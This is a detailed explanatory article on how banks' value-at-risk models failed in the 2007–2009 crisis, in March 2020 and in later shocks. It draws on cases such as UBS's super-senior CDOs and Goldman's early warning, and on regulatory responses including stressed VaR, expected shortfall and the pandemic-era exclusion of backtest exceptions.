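The GARCH benchmark was more accurate than the banks' VaRs before the crisis, with exception rates of 0.7% to 1.1%. During the crisis, it had fewer exceptions than the banks' VaRs at every bank except bank 5, and its exceptions clustered only at bank 4. The GARCH forecast rose immediately after a large loss, so a second loss of the same size was less likely to exceed it. At bank 2, the GARCH VaR averaged more than four times the bank's own figure.

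The benchmarks had one unfair advantage because they were fitted to results that included fees. This made them look better calibrated than the banks' VaRs in calm years. It can't explain their advantage in the crisis, when including fees would have lowered their risk estimates.

Even so, losses exceeded the GARCH VaR on 2.4% to 3.4% of days, and O'Brien and Szerszen reject the expected 1% rate at all five banks. A GARCH model can raise its forecast only after a shock has occurred, so it misses the first large loss in a sudden move. Markets in 2007 and 2008 had many such moves.

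The GARCH model also overreacted at all five banks, where its high forecasts tended to precede days with smaller profits or losses than forecast. This tendency was strongest at banks 2 and 4, where a few enormous losses pushed the forecast far too high. A GARCH VaR can therefore be too low on the day of a jump and too high in the days that follow.

Fat-tailed versions of GARCH helped only a little. One of them, filtered historical simulation, divides each past shock by the volatility forecast for its day and multiplies the result by tomorrow's forecast. A 2% loss on a day with forecast volatility of 1% becomes a 6% loss if tomorrow's forecast is 3%. This method lowered the crisis exception rates at banks 1, 3 and 5 to between 1.9% and 2.9%, but raised them at banks 2 and 4. A version with the Student's *t* distribution did worst at bank 2, with exceptions on 7.1% of days. It treated the bank's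 extreme losses as rare events from a fat tail, so it raised its volatility forecast less after them.

At banks 3 and 5, the banks' own VaRs were better than the GARCH forecasts in one respect. They correlated more strongly with the size of the next day's profit or loss, probably because the banks knew their current positions. These VaRs were too low overall but fairly useful for telling riskier days from safer ones, much as a credit model can lose its calibration but keep its ranking power.

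O'Brien and Szerszen suggest combining the two kinds of information by revaluing current positions at past prices, as historical simulation does, and fitting a volatility model to the results. This could give a better figure for the whole portfolio but would be less useful for managing individual positions, because a bank would need volatility models for thousands of prices and rates to see where the risk lay.

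A faster VaR might also make markets less stable. If many banks use VaR to limit their trading and all their VaRs jump on the same day, they may all have to sell at once, as the quantitative funds did in August 2007. O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that the banks' VaRs had such a strong effect in this crisis, because the VaRs rose together over months rather than days. The slowness of the models may therefore have limited forced selling, but it also left the banks' capital requirements too low early in the crisis.

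### The exceptions that banks disclosed

Banks' public reports show the same sudden change. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, an article in the trade magazine Risk, gives counts of the days in the third quarter of 2007 when banks' losses exceeded their VaR. Most US banks publish VaR at the 95% level, which losses should exceed on about three days a quarter.

| Bank | VaR level | Expected exceptions per quarter | Third quarter of 2007 | Earlier in 2007 |
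|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 0.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 0.6 | 7 | 2 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Lehman's three exceptions are what a correct model would produce, although the article presents all five banks' counts as signs of trouble. A correct model would also produce five or more exceptions, as Goldman's did, in about one quarter in five. The counts at the other three banks are very hard to explain as bad luck. Merrill Lynch, another US investment bank, admitted that its VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses", and Credit Suisse planned to assume higher correlations between assets.

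The 16 exceptions at UBS were its first since 1998. A correct model would have produced about 20 over that period, and the chance of it producing none was less than one in a billion if days were independent. The 1996 rule had no penalty for too few exceptions, so this record would have given UBS the lowest multiplier. The bank then went from no exceptions to well inside the red zone within a quarter, so no quarterly count fell in the yellow zone.

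*Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) puts UBS's total for the full year at 29 exceptions. Together with the magazine's figures, this implies that 13 of these fell in the fourth quarter. In its 2007 annual report, UBS attributed almost all of its net loss of 4.4 billion Swiss francs to US residential mortgage securities and related products, and acknowledged that its risk controls had missed concentrations of highly rated securities.

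Slow adjustment also contributed at many banks. Jorion compared two forecasts of the volatility of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. One gave equal weight to every day of the past year, as most historical simulation models did. The other was a close relative of GARCH,

σ²ₜ₊₁ = 0.94σ²ₜ + 0.06*r*²ₜ,

where *r* is the day's return. From mid-2007, the one-year average was consistently the lower of the two. Volatility had averaged only 0.7% a day from 2004 to 2006, and many institutions had entered 2007 with high leverage.

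Campbell, in *The risk of value-at-risk*, reports from Risk's survey of major banks that almost every category of VaR rose massively at most banks in 2008, most sharply in the last quarter. Exceptions soared as well, so the higher VaRs still weren't keeping up with losses.

### What a VaR model claims

Defenders of VaR reply that critics expected too much from it. Jorion, who wrote a standard textbook on the subject, calls it a misconception to treat VaR as the worst possible loss. A 99% VaR sets no upper bound on losses on the 1% of days when they exceed it. A large loss also doesn't prove that risk was managed badly. US shares lost 38% in 2008, so a fund with half the market's exposure should have lost about 19%. Shares had lost 43% in 1931, and a sound model could have included such a year.

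This is a fair reply to anyone who blames VaR for not showing how much a bank could lose. It doesn't excuse the exception counts, because a VaR model predicts only how often exceptions occur. Jorion accepts this and considers the 29 exceptions at UBS decisive evidence of a flawed system, since two or three were normal.

An exception count treats a loss one dollar above the VaR the same as a loss that ruins the bank. Lehman's three exceptions gave no sign of trouble, and the firm went bankrupt a year later. Another Risk article, *Exceptions to the rule*, concludes from the crisis that exceptions can't be used to predict bank failures or distress. That seems right, since a bank can also fail because of loans outside its trading book or withdrawals by its lenders. But the backtest was designed to detect faulty trading models, and in 2007 it detected several, after the losses had begun.

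The main alternative is expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed the VaR. It reflects the size of those losses but is harder to estimate because a two-year window contains only about five such days. O'Brien and Szerszen calculated it with a GARCH model designed for extreme losses. Before the crisis, the estimates were reasonably close to the banks' actual average losses on those days. During the crisis, the actual averages were 20% to 83% higher than estimated.

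## Which checks gave warning, and the rules written after the crisis

In 2006, VaR backtests did not show which banks were in danger. By Jorion's count, Bear Stearns, UBS and JPMorgan Chase had no exceptions that year, and Goldman Sachs had three, although a correct 95% model would have produced about 13. In 2007, Bear Stearns had 27 exceptions and UBS had 29, while Goldman had ten, still fewer than expected. Goldman had started to cut its mortgage risk in December 2006, although its firm-wide backtest had given no warning.

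The broadest comparison of firms is the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), by bank and securities supervisors from five countries. They sent a questionnaire to eleven of the largest banks and securities firms and met their senior managers in November 2007. Some firms had identified the main risks by mid-2006 and so had up to a year to sell or hedge while doing so was still cheap. At other firms, senior managers did not discuss the risks until 2007, when it was becoming too late to act.

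### How $50 billion disappeared from UBS's risk reports

The largest losses came from collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). To make one, a bank buys slices, often fairly junior ones, of many mortgage pools and sells new securities backed by them. The top layer, called super-senior, loses money only after losses have wiped out the layers below it. Rating agencies gave it their highest rating, AAA.

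Suppose each slice in a CDO starts to lose money when its mortgage pool has lost 5%, and is worthless when the pool has lost 8%. The super-senior layer makes up the top 60% of the CDO. If all the pools do equally badly, the losses are:

| Loss on the mortgages | Loss on the slices in the CDO | Loss on the super-senior layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 6% | 33% | 0% |
| 7% | 67% | 44% |
| 8% | 100% | 100% |

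The super-senior layer loses nothing until mortgage losses reach 6.2%, but it is worthless before they rise another two percentage points. A calm price history therefore provides very little information about its risk.

Jorion describes how UBS's risk models used the history of AAA corporate bonds as a stand-in for that of these securities. The supervisors found the same shortcut at other firms with large losses. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article in Risk, the bank's VaR and stress tests also relied on only five years of data, from a period of growth.

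The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) reports that UBS left its super-senior positions out of key internal risk reports because it viewed them as having no effect on VaR. Most business lines had no limit on the face value they could hold. By the start of the crisis, UBS held about $50 billion of super-senior CDOs, which caused about half of its $42.8 billion of write-downs in 2007 and the first half of 2008.

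Hedging made the positions even less visible. For the largest group of these securities, UBS usually bought protection on only 2% to 4% of their face value, according to its April 2008 report to shareholders, quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. A statistical analysis of past prices had indicated that this would cover any loss, so the desk considered the positions fully hedged. A bank holding $10 billion of such securities with 3% protection would lose nothing if they fell 2% in value, but $2.7 billion if they fell 30%. Senior managers at UBS saw only net figures, in which a hedged position counted as zero.

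UBS's stress tests did not correct the mistake, because they also relied on historical statistics. Staff had considered harsher assumptions but discarded them as unrealistic. The bank also assumed it could sell the AAA securities in its liquidity reserve within a month at an acceptable price, and later wrote them down by almost $2 billion.

Some warnings came from inside the bank. Its research analysts published evidence that the subprime market was getting worse, although they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. Internal auditors told a group risk committee that losses could quickly use up the layers protecting a super-senior CDO. The regulator found no sign that anyone followed this up. The committee did ask for a detailed analysis of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

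The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS's risk managers had seen the danger and ignored it. The people who built the positions trusted the bank's controls and were still adding super-senior CDOs in the second quarter of 2007. The regulator also accepted that bad luck played some part, because closing an in-house hedge fund had distracted senior managers at a critical time. Even so, it concluded that UBS had violated its legal duty to conduct its business properly.

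### Goldman's ten days of losses

Goldman revalued its mortgage positions every day at market prices, and David Viniar, the finance chief, read the daily profit and loss figures. On 14 December 2006, Viniar met senior staff after the mortgage traders reported losses for ten days in a row, according to Truthout's *Goldman Didn't Tell SEC About Mortgage Moves for Months*. The next day, the head of the mortgage business told the team to reduce its stock of risky loans and close losing bets on rising house prices.

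Ten daily losses in a row are fairly weak evidence of a problem. If a desk is equally likely to gain or lose on any day, the chance of at least one such run in a year is about 11%, so a bank with 20 independent desks would see about two a year. For a desk that makes money on 60% of days, the chance is about 1.5%. But Viniar used the losses as a reason to call a meeting, and a false alarm would have wasted little more than the managers' time.

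A VaR backtest could have missed the whole run of losses, because ten losses each smaller than VaR produce no exceptions. Jorion cites a newspaper article for the claim that the losses also exceeded the mortgage desk's VaR for several days. Truthout mentions only the run.

Goldman's later results also reflected a bet that mortgage securities would fall in price. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee report, found that the firm went on to build a net short position in these securities. The position peaked at about $10 billion in February 2007. If the market had recovered that spring, the same decision could have led to a large loss.

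Goldman's warning did not make the financial system safer either, because each security that Goldman sold passed the risk to another investor. The hearing record of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations lists an internal e-mail about the December meeting that includes the phrase "let's be aggressive distributing things".

### What the better checks had in common

The firms that avoided large losses generally worked harder to find out what their securities were worth. Their own staff analysed the loans behind a CDO instead of relying on its rating. Once the turmoil began, some sold a small part of a position to see what price it would fetch, or watched for disputes with trading partners over the value of collateral. By contrast, other firms kept super-senior CDOs on their books at or near face value even as the mortgages behind them deteriorated.

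Poor valuations also make a VaR backtest useless. Suppose a bank records a security at a price of 100 every day for six months, although buyers would pay less and less for it. Because the recorded price never changes, VaR is close to zero and the bank reports no losses, so the backtest shows no exceptions. If the bank then revalues the security at 80, the whole loss appears in one day. The Senior Supervisors Group found that some of the exceptions in 2007 arose this way.

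Some firms noticed changes in default rates in their own mortgage lending businesses and used this information to decide how much risk to take in CDOs. Elsewhere, managers in one part of a firm knew that lending standards were slipping while colleagues in another part kept buying the loans.

The better firms also used several measures of risk with different assumptions. Face value, for example, is a crude measure, but it doesn't depend on past prices or correlations. At UBS, the VaR of the super-senior positions was almost zero, while their face value was about $50 billion. A manager who saw both figures would have had reason to question the VaR figure.

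One firm told the supervisors that it used a 95% VaR with a fast-moving volatility estimate as an early warning. Losses cross a 95% limit more often than a 99% limit, so managers have more occasions to look for something unusual. When firms recalculated VaR with new market data in 2007, most got figures 30% to 80% higher, and some got increases of at least 200%. But one firm found that the latest data for one type of risk were less volatile than the older data. Several firms therefore favoured using short and long histories together.

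A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Viniar could call a meeting and have the mortgage business change course the next day. At UBS, a risk committee rejected hard limits on the size of the balance sheet in March 2007, and the auditors' warning led only to further analysis. Risk managers at some other firms could not persuade senior managers to take extreme scenarios seriously.

These comparisons may overstate how much good management helped. The supervisors interviewed firms after the losses were known, when it was easy to find strengths in the firms that had done well. They studied only one episode, so they couldn't count how often the same checks had raised false alarms. For example, a firm that had sold its mortgages in 2004 on similar evidence would have missed two profitable years.

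The supervisors warned that their findings were provisional. Their report of 6 March 2008 said that all the firms had obtained adequate funding during the turmoil, but ten days later Bear Stearns agreed to an emergency sale to JPMorgan Chase. The evidence from UBS is more convincing than the comparison between firms because it shows step by step how a large position dropped out of the reports.

### Stressed VaR and the trading-book review

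In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second VaR to the capital rules. Stressed VaR applies the market moves from a 12-month period of severe stress to the bank's current positions. In simplified form, the requirement became

capital = *m* × VaR + *m* × stressed VaR,

where *m* is the multiplier, at least 3, that was already part of the 1996 rule.

Suppose a portfolio's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% in calm markets and 3% in the stress period. Its 99% VaR is 2.33% and its stressed VaR is 6.98%. The capital requirement adds the two, so the bank needs four times as much capital as before. If volatility then triples and VaR is slow to respond, the capital is still larger than a perfectly updated VaR alone would have required. Stressed VaR therefore compensates well for the slow adjustment that caused so many exceptions in 2007 and 2008.

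It does much less about the mistake at UBS. If a bank's model treats a position as riskless, the estimated loss stays small even when the model uses data from a worse year. A bank choosing a stress period in 2006 would probably have picked 1998 or 2001, both years when US house prices were rising. The Committee addressed this more directly in the same package by setting separate capital charges for securitized debt, which made banks rely less on their own models for it.

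The Committee completed its Fundamental Review of the Trading Book in 2016 and revised it in 2019. The review replaces VaR with expected shortfall in capital calculations and bars banks from using their own models for securitized debt.

Under the new rule, banks average the worst 2.5% of losses. If returns are normally distributed, the result is almost the same as a 99% VaR, at 2.34 standard deviations compared with 2.33. The two differ more when a portfolio has rare but very large losses. Suppose a bank simulates 1,000 days for two portfolios. In the first, the 25 worst losses are all $10 million. In the second, the five worst are $200 million each and the next 20 are $10 million each. The 99% VaR, roughly the tenth-worst loss, is $10 million for both. Expected shortfall is $10 million for the first and $48 million for the second. But if the simulation uses a history with no such large losses,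 expected shortfall will miss them too.

The review also assumes that different positions take between 10 and 120 days to sell. This would have challenged UBS's belief that it could sell its AAA securities within a month.

Another new test checks the risk model used for each trading desk. Every day, the bank calculates how much the desk's existing positions gained or lost, once with its full pricing system and once with the risk model. If the rank correlation between the two series over 250 days is below 0.7, or their distributions differ too much, the desk must set its capital with a standard formula instead of the model. The formula usually requires more capital.

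This test could expose a bad stand-in before a large loss occurs. Several firms told the Senior Supervisors Group that their measures assigned no net risk to a corporate bond held together with insurance against its default. In such a model, the bond and the insurance always offset exactly. But their prices can move apart, and the bank would then see daily gains and losses that the model couldn't explain. The test needs reliable daily prices, and it can fail a well-hedged desk whose profits are so small that they are mostly noise.

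### Preparing for the last crisis

A common objection to these rules is that a stress period taken from the last crisis prepares banks only for a repeat of that crisis. The trading-book review requires banks to search for their stress period in data going back at least to 2007, so the search includes the financial crisis. But a risk that caused no losses in the years searched may still look small.

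The rule can even increase banks' exposure to the next crisis. Suppose two assets both have a daily standard deviation of 1% in calm markets, but during the stress period the first asset's volatility tripled and the second's did not change. Under the 2009 rule, the second asset needs half as much capital, so banks have a reason to hold more of it, which will leave them more exposed if the next crisis starts there. The quantitative funds had a similar problem in 2007, since replaying the crisis of 1998 would have shown them no danger.

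The objection is weaker for the total amount of capital, because a bank that holds enough to survive another 2008 can use the same capital to absorb losses from a different cause. An old crisis is a reasonable guide to how large losses can be, even though it is a poor guide to which positions will cause them.

Supervisory stress tests are more flexible, because officials can invent a scenario and change it every year. In early 2009 the US authorities tested the 19 largest bank holding companies against a deeper recession than forecasters expected, and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. A bank can't reject a supervisor's scenario as unrealistic, as UBS did with its own. This also helps because, as Jorion mentions, a bank that expects a government rescue has little reason to test itself severely.

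But supervisors can also choose the wrong scenario. The adverse scenario in 2009 assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% that year, but it averaged 9.3%. In the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022, the yield on ten-year government bonds fell, but the actual yield rose steeply that year and caused large losses on bonds.

In a reverse stress test, the bank starts with an outcome such as insolvency and works out what could cause it, so it does not have to guess a scenario first. Jorion notes that the Basel Committee recommended this in 2009. A UBS manager who had asked in 2006 which positions were large enough to lose $20 billion would have had to look at face values, and would probably have found the CDOs without predicting a fall in house prices. The method still depends on a complete list of positions and on managers willing to consider that an apparently safe asset could fail.

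### Which rules apply in December 2026

| Rule | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed VaR | In force since 2013 | In force since the end of 2011 | In force since the end of 2011 |
| Trading-book review | Proposed in 2023, not in force | Delayed to January 2027 | Delayed to January 2027, with a later date proposed for banks' own models |
| Supervisory stress tests | Every year for the largest banks | Every two years | Every two years |
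| Guidance on model risk | 2011 guidance replaced in April 2026 | European Central Bank guide to the models that set capital | Bank regulator's principles in force since May 2024 |

Ten years after the Basel Committee first completed the trading-book review, its rules are still not used to set banks' capital in the US, the EU or the UK. US regulators decided to rewrite their 2023 proposal after strong opposition from banks. The European Commission has postponed the EU's start date twice, partly to avoid holding European banks to stricter rules than their American competitors. In 2025 the UK regulator proposed delaying the rules for banks' own models, which include expected shortfall and the comparison of profits, until January 2028.

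In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its stress-test models and scenarios for public comment. This would let outsiders find errors, but it could also make the models harder to change, as happened with OFHEO's test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

The US guidance on model risk covered every kind of model a bank used, including credit scorecards. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it in 2011, and it became known as SR 11-7. It asked banks to have each model reviewed by people who had not built it and did not depend on its approval. The review had three parts:

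- **Conceptual review** examined whether a model's assumptions and data suited its purpose. At UBS, a reviewer could have asked why corporate bonds were a fair stand-in for CDOs.
- **Ongoing monitoring** watched for changes in products, customers or markets.
- **Outcomes analysis** compared forecasts with results, and included backtests. For models that forecast years ahead, banks were also supposed to track early signs of poor performance.

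The guidance stressed that reviewers needed enough influence to get a model changed, which UBS's auditors had lacked.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk management. The replacement is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the new guidance keeps the main elements of development, validation and monitoring, but excludes generative and agentic AI.

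The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. One argument for this approach is that detailed expectations can turn a review into paperwork. Another is that no rule about models prompted Goldman's decision in 2006. But a reviewer whose managers want to keep a profitable model now has less outside support, and UBS's managers were most confident in their controls just before the losses began.

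## Value-at-risk in March 2020 and in later shocks

The rules that followed the 2008 crisis added stressed VaR to banks' capital requirements but kept the daily VaR and the count of exceptions. Exceptions rose sharply again when the pandemic hit financial markets in March 2020. US banks had 207 in the first quarter, according to the Risk article *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*. About 32 banking groups had to run the backtest, and correct models would have produced about 20 exceptions in total.

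*Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) examines these failures using confidential data from 25 banks. The nine that the Federal Reserve supervises as systemically important had 57 exceptions in the quarter, an average of 6.3 each. Over 62 trading days, a correct model would have averaged 0.6. Another Risk article, *Systemic US banks incurred 42 VAR breaches in Q1*, lists eight exceptions at Wells Fargo, seven each at JPMorgan and Bank of America, and none at BNY Mellon. Some losses were more than four times the VaR.

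Many of the 57 exceptions involved losses in several markets at once. Credit trading contributed to 50 of them, interest-rate trading to 32 and share trading to 20. The nine banks lost $6.3 billion on those days, almost two thirds of it from credit and interest rates.

### Whether a better model would have passed

Abboud and colleagues tested whether the banks' models were at fault. They calculated how many exceptions several standard models would have had on a simple portfolio split equally among US shares, Treasury bonds and highly rated corporate bonds.

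| Model | Exceptions, first quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|
| GARCH, data and weights updated daily | 6 |
| GARCH, data updated daily, weights updated biweekly | 6 |
| GARCH, data updated daily, weights from 2019 | 9 |
| Historical simulation, data updated daily | 9 |
| Historical simulation, week-old data | 9 |
| GARCH, week-old data, weights from 2019 | 11 |

The comparison included versions with week-old data because banks sometimes take time to load new prices into their models. The delay made no difference to historical simulation on this portfolio, since one week barely changes a year of data. GARCH did worst of all with old data and old weights, because its advantage comes from reacting to the last few days.

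The model's estimated weights changed during the crash, with the weight on the latest squared shock rising from 0.29 on 6 March to 0.39 by 28 March. Suppose the model forecast a volatility of 1% for today and the portfolio then fell by 4%. Tomorrow's forecast would be 2.3% with the earlier weights and 2.6% with the later ones, which make the VaR about 16% higher.

The later weights also imply that high volatility lasts much longer. The weights on the latest squared shock and on the previous variance added up to 0.87 before the crash and 0.996 after it. Half of a jump in variance should fade in about five trading days under the earlier weights and about eight months under the later ones. But these estimates are imprecise. The rise in the shock weight is about as large as the standard error of the later estimate, so on its own it is weak evidence that the market had begun to behave differently.

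Abboud and colleagues conclude that unusual markets caused most of the exceptions, because the large banks averaged 6.3, close to the best benchmark's six, even though the banks' portfolios were much more complicated. But the best benchmark also failed badly, since a correct model would have six or more exceptions in 62 days only about once in 26,000 quarters if exceptions were independent. The banks' models were probably not unusually bad, but the comparison doesn't show that they were good enough.

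The comparison also mixes the effect of the model with that of the portfolio. O'Brien and Szerszen had avoided this problem in their study of 2007 to 2009 by fitting GARCH to each bank's own profits and losses. Abboud and colleagues also acknowledge that banks tend to set VaR too high in normal times. A model that adjusts slowly but starts with a generous margin can therefore have as few exceptions as one that adjusts quickly but starts with none.

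### How far markets moved

The study compares market moves in early 2020 with those of 2007 to 2009, and with the severe scenario the Federal Reserve published on 6 February 2020 for its annual stress test. In the table, a basis point (bp) is a hundredth of a percentage point, and a spread is the extra yield investors demand for holding a riskier bond. The VIX is an index of the volatility investors expect in US shares, calculated from option prices.

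| Market measure | Worst day, first quarter of 2020 | 1-in-100 day, 2007 to 2009 | Largest move within the quarter, 2020 | February 2020 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year Treasury yield | −21 bp | −17 bp | −134 bp | −60 bp |
| S&P 500 | −12% | −6% | −34% | −26% |
| VIX | +25 points | +7 points | +71 points | +49 points |
| Five-year municipal bond spread | +52 bp | +14 bp | +215 bp | +28 bp |
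| Pound against the dollar | −3.7% | −2.3% | −13.0% | −3.2% |
| Spread on an investment-grade credit index | +33% | +10% | +247% | +433% |

The first two columns make 2020 look somewhat more extreme than it was, because they compare the worst day of one period with the 1-in-100 day of the other. The years 2007 to 2009 had about 756 trading days, so seven or eight were worse than the figures in the table. The S&P 500's worst one-day fall in 2008 was 9%. The 12% fall in March 2020 was therefore a third larger than the worst day of the earlier crisis, rather than twice as large. It was still very severe for a model trained on 2019 data.

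The Federal Reserve's scenario was far too mild for some markets. Spreads on US municipal bonds widened by more than seven times the assumed amount. The ten-year yield fell by more than twice the assumed amount over the quarter, although its range from 6 to 27 March was 64 basis points, close to the assumed change.

For the credit index, by contrast, the Federal Reserve's February scenario was harsher than what happened, yet credit trading contributed to more exceptions than any other business. A VaR model that estimates risk from the past year of prices cannot use such a scenario.

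### Why banks made money while failing the test

The US backtest uses hypothetical profit and loss, the measure that the Basle Committee recommended in 1996 for a second test. Unlike actual profit and loss, it leaves out fees, interest and the results of the day's new trades.

Suppose a bank has a VaR of $50 million. Its overnight positions lose $80 million, but it earns $100 million by trading with clients during the day. The bank makes $20 million overall but still records an exception, because the overnight loss exceeds its VaR.

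Trading volumes rose sharply in March 2020. On the most turbulent days, the largest banks' gains on new positions offset most of their losses on old ones, and over the month their trading was profitable.

The profits made the exceptions less dangerous, but they don't show whether VaR was accurate, because VaR forecasts losses on the positions a bank already holds. Banks also can't count on such profits in every crisis. In 2008 trading volumes fell sharply, and banks had large trading losses.

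The exception counts from the two crises are also hard to compare because they rest on different measures. O'Brien and Szerszen used reported trading results, which included fees. A count on that basis for March 2020 would have been lower than 57, possibly much lower.

### How regulators excused the exceptions

Under the 1996 rule, six exceptions in 250 days raise a bank's capital multiplier from 3 to 3.5. The exceptions of early 2020 would have raised required capital across all US banks by about $3.3 billion, or 9% of the total for market risk without relief. Regulators feared that banks would respond by lending less and withdrawing from trading with clients, which would have deepened the downturn.

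US regulators first let banks keep their end-of-2019 multiplier until 30 September 2020 while they asked banks what had caused each exception. They then excluded every exception from 6 to 27 March, for all banks. Exceptions outside those 16 trading days still counted, because regulators traced most of them to month-end revaluations or to risks particular to one bank.

The UK's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), let multipliers rise but allowed banks to offset any resulting increase in capital with an equal cut in the capital they held for risks missing from their VaR models (*Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach*, 2020). In the euro area, the ECB (2020) lowered a different part of the multiplier, the one supervisors set to allow for weaknesses in a bank's model.

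Critics objected that the euro-area measure favoured banks with worse models. *Rewards for failure*, an article in Risk, pointed out that banks with better models were the least able to offset the increase in their multipliers. For example, exceptions might add 0.5 to the multiplier at two banks where the supervisor had already added 0.1 at the first for minor weaknesses and 0.8 at the second for serious ones. The first bank could offset only a fifth of the increase, while the second could offset all of it. The UK measure could have had a similar effect, since a bank whose VaR left out few risks had little other capital to cut.

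The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2020/873* (2020) soon provided a more direct method by letting supervisors exclude exceptions from 2020 and 2021, case by case, if they did not result from deficiencies in the model. The UK was still applying EU rules, and the PRA's *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) ended the earlier offset on 30 September and told banks to apply for exclusions under the new law. The EU rule was stricter on paper than the US approach, which excused exceptions that fell within the same three weeks whether the model was slow or fast.

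### Unusual markets or slow models

Unusual markets explain a bank's first exception better than its fifth. No model based on past prices could have predicted in February how volatile March would be. But after a week of very large losses, everyone knew that volatility was high, and a good VaR should have risen to reflect it.

Chris Anderson and Dennis Mawhirter looked for this kind of delay in data from individual trading desks in *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis*, a chapter in a 2023 book edited by David Lynch, Iftekhar Hasan and Akhtar Siddique. They found that a desk's exceptions over the past ten trading days and the level of the VIX both helped predict new exceptions. Past exceptions were a stronger predictor during the pandemic crisis than in 2019.

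Like the clusters of exceptions in 2007 and 2008, this suggests that the models adjusted too slowly. The VIX result reflects at least as badly on the banks, because anyone can look up the index during the trading day.

Anderson is an author of both studies, and the Federal Reserve study cites the desk-level work as evidence that the models were slow to reflect new information. Its authors all worked for the Federal Reserve, one of the regulators that had granted the relief, so it is worth checking how far the study's own numbers support that decision.

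On the simple portfolio, historical simulation had nine exceptions, the fastest GARCH model had six, and a correct model would have had about one. Slowness therefore accounts for roughly three of the nine. Most of the others came from moves that even a fast model did not predict, although a model that used option prices as well as past returns might have avoided some of them.

This supports the regulators' view that markets were the larger cause, although slow models clearly contributed. But the desks' exceptions in March 2020 largely shared a cause, so data from many desks amount to little more than one observation of how VaR models behave in a panic.

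Exceptions caused by markets are also hard to separate from those caused by models, since every exception is a market move that the model did not allow for. A supervisor could separate them more precisely by running a fast benchmark on each bank's own positions and excusing only the days on which the benchmark also failed. If a bank had nine exceptions and the benchmark failed on six of those days, three would stay on the bank's record.

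Without such a rule, excusing failures removes most of what supervisors can learn from a backtest about a regime change. If they delete the exceptions from the three worst weeks of the year, the remaining days mostly show how the model performs in ordinary markets. The records from before 2007 had the same weakness. Banks that expect to be excused also have less reason to pay for a model that reacts faster.

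The case for capital relief is strong, but regulators could have postponed the penalty without deleting the exceptions. The first US measure did this by freezing the multiplier without altering the count of exceptions. The exceptions would have dropped out of the 250-day window by the end of March 2021 anyway, so deleting them later spared banks at most about six months of higher multipliers.

The trading-book rules due to replace VaR in capital calculations keep this discretion. In a crisis, supervisors may hold down the multiplier and let a trading desk keep its model after it fails the tests. According to the consultancy Zanders, the European Banking Authority has drafted standards for which indicators mark a period of extreme stress. Agreeing on the indicators in advance would make it harder to excuse a model just because its failure is expensive.

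### Exceptions after 2020

Risk has continued to count exceptions at US banks. The figures below come from *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* and from Risk's articles on 2020 and 2025.

| Period | Exceptions per quarter |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2020 | 207 |
| Second quarter of 2020 to third quarter of 2021 | 7 or fewer |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 to first quarter of 2023 | 10 to 30 |
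| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 15 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 34 |

If all the models had been correct, the 34 banks that used value-at-risk models at the end of 2024 would have produced about 21 exceptions a quarter. The totals for 2022 were roughly at that level, although Risk treats the counts from late 2021 onwards as a sign that volatility was straining the models. The count for the second quarter of 2025 was about 60% higher than expected.

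The calm period is harder to reconcile with correct models, because seven or fewer exceptions a quarter means VaR was much too high. One likely reason is that the banks' data windows still included the enormous losses of March 2020. A two-year window would have included them until the spring of 2022. A model that adjusts slowly can therefore set VaR too low when a crisis starts and too high for a long time after it ends.

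Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 caused some European banks' models to fail. FX Markets' *Fortunes of VAR* reported that banks with large Russian derivatives positions risked higher capital requirements, which their risk managers thought unjust. The EU's special exclusion could not help them because it covered only 2020 and 2021. In the US, exceptions had already increased in the last quarter of 2021, and *Risk* attributes the volatility of those years to changes in monetary policy as well as geopolitics.

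President Trump announced new US tariffs on 2 April 2025, and markets swung sharply for weeks. JPMorgan had two exceptions that quarter, its fifth and sixth in nine months, and its multiplier rose to 3.5. The tariffs only partly explain the increase, because four of the six exceptions came before April. According to *JP Morgan's VAR limits blown twice during haywire Q1*, one loss in late 2024 was 262% of VaR.

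Six exceptions are also weaker evidence of a bad model than they seem. A correct model has six or more in 250 days about 4% of the time, so one or two of 34 banks would be expected to have such a record at any time even if all their models were correct.

*Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan's market RWAs* reports a $4.1 billion increase in the bank's risk-weighted assets, the total from which regulators calculate required capital. At the basic rate of 8%, that increase requires about $330 million in capital. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* seems to misread the figure when it reports that the bank had to hold billions more in capital.

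As in 2020, the exceptions came in a profitable quarter. Goldman Sachs lost $153 million and $142 million on its two exception days, but its trading revenue averaged $119 million a day. Revenue includes fees and new trades, which exceptions exclude, so this average does not show that Goldman must have had ten or more days with profits of $200 million, as Global Trading infers.

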